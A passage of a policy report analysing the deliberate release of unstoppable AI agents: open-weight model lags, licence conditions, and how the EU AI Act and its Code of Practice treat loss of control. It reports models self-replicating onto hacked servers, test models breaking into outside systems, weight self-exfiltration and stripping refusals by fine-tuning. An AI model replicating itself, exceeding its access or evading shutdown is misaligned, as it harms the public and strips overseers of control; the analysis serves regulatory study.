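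The expectation that a rival will soon publish an equal model is also a poor excuse for publishing first. If the tenth developer in the example waited six months, the delay would avoid about 0.12 percentage points of risk, even if someone else then published an equal model. That reduction may or may not justify the delay, but the developer still has to consider it.

### How far open models are behind

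How much time such restraint could gain depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to the technology site The Decoder. AISI also calls the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible".

The gap depends heavily on the subject. When Moonshot published K3 in July 2026, The Decoder reported that it came close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks but was well behind in hacking and mathematics. K3.1 Pro has since scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On December 3, 2026, it led the open-weight models on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

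As of December 2026, the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones overall, but roughly level with several of them at the kind of computer work an autonomous agent does. They are further behind the models that companies keep for internal use. Developers of closed models can treat the gap as a warning period. If a closed model proves able to replicate itself reliably, an open model with similar abilities may be available to download within about half a year.

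### What openness is good for

A fair account of a developer's duty must include the harm of never publishing weights. Other companies now use open models to compete. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own agent, that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its lower-level work, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data. If only a few companies offered capable models, their customers would have to accept whatever prices and rules those companies set.

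Researchers benefit too, including those who study the release of autonomous AI. Air and colleagues could give the Claude and GPT models something to copy only because Qwen's weights were public. OpenAI avoided training gpt-oss's written reasoning to look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could study how well such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI also expects open models to be especially useful for health care in places where people can't use an online service because of cost or privacy.

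Meta observes that an AI that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them before anyone attacks. Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro therefore weakens the model for defenders as well as attackers. A hospital's security team that downloads it, for example, gets a less capable assistant. The team could retrain the model, but an attacker is more likely to do so.

Another argument for publishing weights concerns the concentration of power. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* objects to what it sees as a few leading companies' story that open models are dangerous and their own guarded models protect everyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models whose weights had not been published broke into Hugging Face, which partly supports the objection. Concentration also makes an insider more dangerous. If one company had a far better model than everyone else and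 its chief executive chose to release an agent, outsiders would have no comparable model to help them find it or defend against it.

These are good reasons to publish many models, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable one immediately. DoorDash would probably lose little by getting a model for lower-level work six months later, while a company like Cursor, which competes directly with the leading developers, might lose a lot. The developer could give defenders early access under an agreement without giving it to everyone else.

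Moonshot already leaves a short interval between launching a model and publishing its weights. It put K3 online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, tested the model's hacking abilities before the weights came out. According to The Decoder, it found that K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits, and Moonshot published the weights anyway.

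Eleven days is enough for a hacking test but probably too short to learn how customers' agents behave when left alone for weeks. A longer interval would let the developer observe this behavior on its own service, where it can still intervene. If it finds that customers are trying to make agents nobody can stop, and that the model is good at helping them, it can withhold the weights. A developer whose model would be the most capable open one seems to owe at least a replication test on an altered version, enough time on its own servers to see how people use the model, and a willingness to cancel publication if the results are bad.

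### What a licence can do

A developer can attach conditions to its weights through a licence. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and share the model. It also published a separate usage policy. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls that licence restrictive.

The restrictions mostly protect Moonshot's business. TechInformed reports that companies offering K3 as a service may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, defined as use that gives third parties no access to the software, its outputs or its abilities. A released agent that sold its services to strangers might not qualify as internal use, but the licence would then require only a separate agreement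 or Moonshot's branding, neither of which helps keep the agent under human control.

A licence could forbid anyone to start an agent that no human can stop, and require anyone who modifies the model to pass the same condition on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already has suitable wording. According to TechInformed's summary of its guidance, the centre advises organisations to decide who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, all before connecting it to real data. Making that advice a licence condition would give the developer grounds to act against a business that ignored it, and give model hosts a clear reason to remove an altered version advertised as unstoppable. The developer would have to draft the condition carefully, because licence terms also affect whether a model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption.

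These conditions would influence people who can be identified and have something to lose. An anonymous releaser can ignore them, and a thief never agreed to them. The developer would usually learn of a breach only after the agent had harmed someone. It could then sue the releaser and perhaps win, but a court cannot make the releaser switch off an agent they no longer control.

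## What does the EU AI Act require of model providers?

The EU AI Act makes some of these precautions a legal duty. A company that offers one of the most capable models in the European Union must find and reduce large-scale risks from it, including risks from what other people do with it. But the Act never mentions deliberate release, so whether a company has to plan for it depends on how one reads a few phrases that seem to be about other dangers.

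### Who counts as a provider

The duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. *Article 101*, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Giving away a model's weights therefore doesn't exempt its developer from the Act.

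A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts both online access and downloads as making a model available. The company's location makes no difference, according to a separate Commission Q&A. Moonshot AI has the same duties as a French company once it offers Kimi K3 to people in the EU.

A releaser is usually not a provider, because someone who downloads or steals a model and starts an agent has not offered the model to anybody. These rules can therefore affect releasers only through what they require of developers. A developer that trained a model, offered it to nobody and released it as an agent could argue that it was not a provider either, because it had never placed anything on the market.

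### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

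A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The provider can then contest the classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider would have to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computation used.

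Training computation is a poor guide to how useful a model would be to someone who wants to release an autonomous AI. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters would exceed the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹³). Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, copied itself onto hacked servers in tests by Air and colleagues. If its developer trained it on less text than that, the Act does not presume that it carries systemic risk.

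The Commission could still designate such a model. The criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, which is relevant to agents. But the Commission would have to find the model equivalent to the most advanced ones, and a small model that is only good at keeping a server running might not be.

The presumption may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5–15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or add capability tests. One such test could measure how long an agent can keep itself running.

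### What Article 55 requires

Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
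- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks is the most important for deliberate release. It covers risks from the model's development, from placing it on the market and from its "use", without specifying whose use or for what purpose. A provider therefore can't ignore people who might deliberately release autonomous AI just because its terms of service forbid it. The provider has to consider that risk whether the release would count as misuse or misalignment.

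The definition of systemic risk is harder to meet. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. A provider could argue that deliberate release fails the first condition, because a model with only 27 billion parameters can already replicate itself in tests.

That argument is fair for an agent that only stays online, but much weaker for a model like OpenAI's Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Releasing that model would be dangerous because of abilities that few others have.

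### Where deliberate release fits in recital 110

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They don't create duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists risks that international discussions had identified, including "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

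Deliberate release doesn't fit either half of that phrase well unless the releaser means harm. A release out of sympathy for the AI is "misuse" only if that term includes any use the provider forbids. The releaser also intends the loss of control, so it isn't "unintended" for them, although the provider and everyone else may not have wanted it. The recital doesn't specify which human's intent matters.

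Self-replication has its own entry, which covers models that make copies of themselves, regardless of intent. It would include copying that a user asked for, while the UK AI Security Institute's definition covers only unprompted copying. But it would not include a single agent on one rented server.

| Release | Closest wording in recital 110 | Closest risk in the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| To commit large-scale cyberattacks | "Intentional misuse"; offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber offence |
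| Out of sympathy for the AI, without copying | None that fits exactly | Loss of control, if that includes intended cases |
| For any motive, with an agent that copies itself | Self-replication | Loss of control, which names self-replication as a possible cause |

A release that fits none of these entries could still be a systemic risk, because the recital's list is not exhaustive. Under the recital, systemic risk also depends on a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider distributes it and whether people can remove its guardrails. These factors closely match a release from downloaded weights.

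The entries still matter because companies organise their tests and teams around such headings. Gardhouse and colleagues treat loss of control as a problem with an agent's performance, not as misuse. A company that divided its work this way might leave deliberate release to a team that only checks whether agents follow instructions.

### What the Code means by loss of control

Providers must comply with Article 55, and they can show that they do by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires signatories to assess four risks for each systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

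It defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ..." and lists possible causes, such as misalignment, deception and self-replication. It does not specify whether the definition applies if one of those humans wanted control to be lost.

On a broad reading, the definition covers deliberate release, because it describes a result that is the same whether an agent escapes or somebody releases it. "Humans" naturally means people in general, and the agent's future victims did not agree to give up control. The list of causes is also open, since it says only that the risks "may emerge" from them. Elsewhere, the chapter tells signatories to consider the level of human oversight, how easily people can remove guardrails, and the number and motives of malicious actors. It asks them to interpret everything in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic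 risk.

The first argument for the narrow reading is the word "losing", since people don't usually say they lost something they threw away. The listed causes are also mostly traits or actions of models, whereas the definitions of weapons risk and cyber risk refer to "malicious actors". The drafters may therefore have left malicious actors out of the definition of loss of control on purpose. They also say they took account of recital 110, which connects control with the word "unintended".

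The broad reading may also cover too much, which favors the narrow one. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can shut down every copy. If that alone counted as loss of control, then so would every publication of a systemic-risk model. The drafters can't have meant this, because the chapter contains rules for published models. The broad reading must therefore be about particular running copies and whether anyone can stop each of them.

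The broad reading is better, mainly because the chapter says that its purpose should guide interpretation, and ignoring an uncontrollable agent because one person wanted it serves no protective purpose. But a company could reasonably adopt the narrow reading in good faith. The Commission could settle the matter with one sentence of guidance.

A signatory that chose the narrow reading would still have to look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. The chapter's description of such risks includes two features that fit deliberate release: the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, and a small number of people can cause it. However, a signatory must always assess the four named risks and set measurable capability levels for them. For other risks, it first decides whether they qualify as systemic, and it may use looser criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

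### A releaser scenario, step by step

Suppose a signatory plans to publish the weights of a new model, and someone on its safety team proposes a scenario. A person downloads the model, trains away its refusals, spends $10,000 on a server, sets up an agent there and destroys the password.

The signatory must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, but decides how many to write and in how much detail. Nothing in the chapter requires a scenario of deliberate release, and leaving it out would make the later steps much easier to pass.

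The next step is to gather evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. This evidence could include Sigil's software for agents with no human operator, the MJ Rathbun case and the published replication tests.

The signatory then tests the model, using testers who must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the "misuse actors" in the scenario. If the scenario includes someone who deliberately releases the model, the testers should retrain it and give it a working server, money and accounts. They may test an agent without these resources if the scenario includes only an accidental escape. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and normally also requires outside evaluators.

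The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate". For loss of control, it must also define measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. One level might be the ability to stay online for 30 days in the closed-network test suggested in the previous section. The signatory chooses the levels and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify its choices to the AI Office and leave a safety margin in case people get past its safeguards.

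Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the signatory distributes the model. The chapter says they may have to withstand fine-tuning attacks, for example, so refusals that disappear after a day of retraining should count for little in a model that anyone can download. It also suggests limiting access to vetted users, holding back the weights at first, and building tools that identify agents and monitor incidents. For the most capable open model, holding back the weights may be the only one of these measures that works against someone who wants to release an autonomous AI.

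Finally, the signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must take the necessary steps, which can include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then add safeguards and assess the risk again. This requirement is the closest the chapter comes to a duty to prevent deliberate release. It is stronger than a company's promise in its own safety framework because a regulator can ask to see the signatory's reasoning.

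But the signatory still decides for itself whether its model is fit to launch, and the chapter does not make it wait for approval. It sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the signatory is acting in good faith.

### After the launch

Signatories must keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. If they run it themselves, they can study logs. For published weights, the suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums and social media. Such monitoring might reveal a deliberate release only if the person responsible posts about it.

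The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model was involved in, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

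The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. If the model's weights are published, it may never learn this. A released agent that pays its bills and has not yet harmed anyone doesn't meet any of these descriptions, even if the signatory knows about it. This gap is unfortunate because an agent would be easiest to stop before it had spread. The Commission could fill it by asking providers to report any agent running on their models that apparently nobody can shut down.

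The five-day rule is more useful when someone steals a model's weights, because the AI Office should learn of the theft before the thief or a buyer has had much time to get an agent running.

### Open-source models and published weights

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to all providers of general-purpose models, including models without systemic risk. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires them to consider whether someone might deliberately release an autonomous AI.

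Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and usage. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exemption.

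This limit on the exemption is sensible. Publishing a model gives outsiders some of the information that the documentation would contain, so excusing a small developer from the paperwork does little harm. But publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it safer.

The exemption could discourage developers from forbidding deliberate release in their licences, a useful precaution suggested earlier. The exemption requires a "free and open-source licence", and a regulator might decide that a licence banning one kind of use doesn't qualify. A small developer that added the ban would then have to provide more documentation than one that allowed any use. The Commission could prevent this by confirming that a narrow safety condition is compatible with the exemption.

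Under the Code, developers may publish the weights of systemic-risk models, but doing so changes some of their duties. The commitment to protect a model's weights applies only until the signatory publishes them, and it doesn't apply if a more capable model is already available to download. This exemption makes sense because most thieves could take the better model instead. But the chapter doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as coding and hacking.

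Signatories can also do less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, but the chapter requires that they foresee no materially different way for the risk to occur. This should rule out using a hosted model as the comparison for an open one with the same test scores, because a releaser who downloads the open model can never be cut off.

### Insiders and models not yet on the market

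The Code's security rules cover insiders more explicitly than most company frameworks do. They define insider threats to include "senior management", disgruntled employees and models that copy themselves to outside systems. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. These must include insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

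The measures are less ambitious. They include background checks, staff training on recognising insider threats, limits on how many people can access the weights outside a restricted interface, and an alert when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device. These might stop an engineer, but a chief executive could probably order staff to turn the alert off.

The chapter's rules on internal responsibility help a little. A signatory can meet them by making a board committee responsible for overseeing risk and an executive who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring it. At least two parties could then object to an order to release an agent. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who discovered a plan to release an agent could therefore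 tell a regulator, which none of the company frameworks discussed earlier provides for.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to a company's best unlaunched model, the one an insider would most want. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that it has no duties for such a model until launch, and that a release by its own staff would therefore not breach the Act.

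Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and the Code asks for assessment both before and after launch. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt, unless they are models with systemic risk. A company whose staff use such a model every day to write code may therefore have placed it on the market before launching it. A model that exists only in a test environment probably falls outside this rule.

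The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model did much the same during a cybersecurity test. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, an insider could release a model from a test environment before the provider's duties for that model began.

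### Who has signed

By August 2026, the Commission had listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, were not on the list.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, but they have to show the Commission that they have other adequate means of doing so. The absence of the two Chinese companies matters for deliberate release because they publish some of the most capable open models. The Code names loss of control as a risk that signatories must at least assess. Article 55 mentions neither loss of control nor self-replication, so a company that hasn't signed could more easily conclude that it doesn't have to consider people who might deliberately release an autonomous AI.

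### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

Article 101, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, ignored a request for information, gave misleading answers, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested. The provider gets a hearing first and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

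Negligence is the most likely ground in a case about deliberate release. In 2024, a provider that had never considered the possibility could have argued that it was unforeseeable. That argument would be harder to make now that Air and colleagues have shown models replicating and people sell hosting for agents with no operator.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. On September 11, after the summer's break-ins, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed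 over documents voluntarily, Constantin writes, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. All three would also help against deliberate release, although the investigations concern agents that nobody meant to release. Reports so far describe requests for information, not fines.

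The EU insists that the Act is strong enough because companies that don't assess and reduce risks face massive fines or even bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). This argument is more convincing for hosted models than for open ones. The AI Office also has few people to check companies' reasoning. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), while the Code's lead drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit.

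Withdrawing a hosted model from the EU could cut off released agents that use it through European accounts. If the model's weights are public, the Commission can fine the developer and stop further distribution by companies it can reach, but copies people have already downloaded will still work.

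## What does the EU AI Act require of deployers and modifiers?

Businesses that build agents from someone else's model, alter the model or run the finished agent have lighter duties under the EU AI Act than the provider of a systemic-risk model. A few of those duties would make deliberate release illegal, but only for agents with certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and not before December 2027.

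### From the model to the running agent

The Act treats an AI model and an AI system as different things. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds at least an interface, and an agent is normally a system with a general-purpose model inside it, as the European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

A system provider develops a system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it. A company that connects a hosted model to its own email and payment accounts can therefore be a system provider even if it never sells the resulting agent.

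The deployer is the person, company or public body that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

The words "under its authority" cause a problem after a release. The agent is then under nobody's authority, so the releaser could argue that they had stopped using it and that their duties as a deployer had ended. Manita and Amari also argue that the Act's division between providers and deployers cannot settle who is accountable when the "deployer" is itself an autonomous agent with no legal standing. But somebody put the agent in that position, so the better reading is that the release is itself a use of the system, the last one under the releaser's authority, and that the releaser must answer for it.

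### What a deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Four of them bear on deliberate release:

| Duty | What a release does to it |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Breaches it, if the instructions call for supervision |
| Give human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Leaves those people with no means of intervening |
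| Monitor the system; if it appears to pose a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities | Makes suspension impossible, and perhaps monitoring too |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | May avoid it, because the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control |

The oversight duty is the closest the Act comes to banning release. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it while it is running and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer must appoint those people. If a business destroyed the only password to a high-risk agent, its overseers could no longer interrupt it. The duty applies whatever the releaser's motive, including sympathy for the AI.

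Manita and Amari compare Article 14 with the rules of LLVM, an open-source software project whose contributors must be able to answer questions about AI-written code themselves. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't require proof that anyone understands what the system is doing. MJ Rathbun's operator was able to oversee the agent but hardly did so.

The Act requires very little for agents that are not high-risk. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, without guaranteeing any particular level of it. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the EU did not postpone this duty when it postponed others in 2026. Neither article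 requires that anyone be able to stop the agent.

### What makes an agent high-risk

An agent can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

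Both routes depend mainly on the system's intended purpose. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out that a powerful model does not by itself make an agent high-risk. An agent that summarises internal documents may bring few duties, but connecting it to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants can make it high-risk.

Autonomy does not make an agent high-risk either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain that human involvement does not affect classification because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. This prevents a company from escaping the rules by having a clerk approve every decision. By the same logic, an agent that sells posters does not become high-risk when all human involvement is removed.

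The likelihood that somebody will deliberately release an AI system does not in itself make the system high-risk under the EU AI Act. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A provider that knows some customers want unstoppable agents therefore does not have to treat its product as high-risk for that reason.

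General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues read the draft as making such a system high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms will not be enough if the provider's other material shows that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

DLA Piper (2026) places more emphasis on the user, who decides what a tool such as Microsoft Copilot is for and may take on a provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use. The two accounts are compatible if the provider's documents determine the product's status as sold and the customer becomes responsible for departing from them.

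Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification includes a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. Removing the stop control from a high-risk agent seems to fit that description. Someone who did so before releasing the agent would become its provider and would immediately be in breach of Article 14.

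The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The Commission took comments on the draft until July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act that took effect on July 27, postponed them. Parliament adopted it on June 16 and the Council, which represents the member states, on June 29. Duties for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028.

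The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

It is reasonable to wait for an agreed way to measure a hiring system's accuracy before making companies prove it. The case for waiting is much weaker for a stop control, because a company can keep a working password without a European standard.

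Some systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus also clarified the Act's grace period. Under Article 111, the Act will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market or in service only if their design later changes significantly. An agent released in November 2027 might have nobody left to redesign it. It might change itself, but the article does not mention this possibility.

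The Omnibus also changed Article 25. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

That exception is fair to a company whose customer ignored its terms, but the customer may then have to design human oversight for an agent without learning how it tends to fail. The article separately requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help they will give the provider of a high-risk system. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but those who publish general-purpose models are not.

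### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Someone who alters the model, and not just the system around it, may become a model provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

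For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it with 10²¹ operations does not make the modifier a provider, because that is one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The fine-tune in the example would still fall below the threshold by a factor of more than three thousand.

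Smaller models give a similar result. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on that much text would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 27 billion × 300 million). If the model did not carry systemic risk and nobody could estimate the computation used to train it originally, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, nearly 700 times higher.

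The Commission argues that the modifier should assess systemic risk after such a large modification because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how that risk will change. This is a sensible reason for setting the line so high, and it implies that the original provider can be expected to foresee smaller changes, such as the removal of refusals, and should plan for them under Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk. But if the model doesn't carry systemic risk, neither its developer nor the person who removes its refusals has to consider who might release the modified model.

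Computation is a poor measure of a modification's danger, as it is of systemic risk, because fine-tuning can make a model much more willing to help a releaser without adding to its abilities. The Commission could still treat someone who makes a small but dangerous modification as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test includes systemic risk. That would surprise readers of its FAQ, in which the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above one third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

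If a modifier crosses the threshold and the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55. However, a modifier is a provider only if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity.

Developers can still bind modifiers through a licence. The guidelines largely settle the earlier doubt about whether a developer that bans deliberate release would lose the Act's open-source exemption. The Commission accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A narrow ban on starting agents that nobody can stop seems to qualify, provided the developer can show that such agents would pose a significant risk.

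### Three releasers

Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model, trains away its refusals over a weekend, sets it up as an agent on a rented server and destroys the password because they believe the AI deserves to be free. Nothing in the Act forbids this release. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act's rules do not cover private use of AI systems. The fine-tune is also far below the one-third threshold, and the hobbyist has not supplied the model to anyone.

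The hobbyist might no longer be exempt if the agent were set up to sell translations, because the use would look less private. Even then, the hobbyist would at most be responsible for an agent that is not high-risk, and would have no duty to keep control of it. The exemption for private users depends on the user's purpose, not on how many people the agent affects. This makes sense for people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday, but less sense for an agent that will deal with strangers for months.

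Suppose a start-up builds a customer-service agent for its online shop on a hosted model. It is then both the provider and the deployer of the system, so it has more duties. It must train its staff appropriately and make sure that customers know they are talking to an AI. When the business fails, the founder gives the agent the remaining cryptocurrency, switches it to a downloaded model on a server that nobody can access, and leaves it to sell its services. The Act does not forbid this either.

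If the agent instead decided which customers could have credit, the start-up would need working human oversight from December 2027, because assessing people's creditworthiness is an Annex III use. Releasing the agent would then breach Articles 14 and 26. The start-up could not avoid this by having one agent talk to customers and another make the decision. According to Wilson Sonsini, the draft guidelines treat linked systems that influence a decision in this way as a single system.

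The penalty might not deter the founder. Breaching the deployer duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with €1 million in turnover would pay at most €30,000, and one that has already failed may have no money left to pay it.

A released agent might also take on a new purpose without anyone's instruction. If the shop's former agent began offering to screen job applicants, the founder could truthfully say they never chose that purpose. An employer that accepted the offer would be using the agent for hiring. Because that is a high-risk purpose, the employer could become the agent's provider under Article 25, and would then have to oversee a system it had no power to stop.

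The third releaser is a firm that sells agents built to run themselves. Its advertising resembles that of Automaton, the software described earlier, which needs "No human operator". As a system provider, the firm is the easiest of the three for a regulator to find. If it promotes its agents for any kind of work, the draft guidelines suggest that they may be high-risk, in which case each would need a stop control from December 2027.

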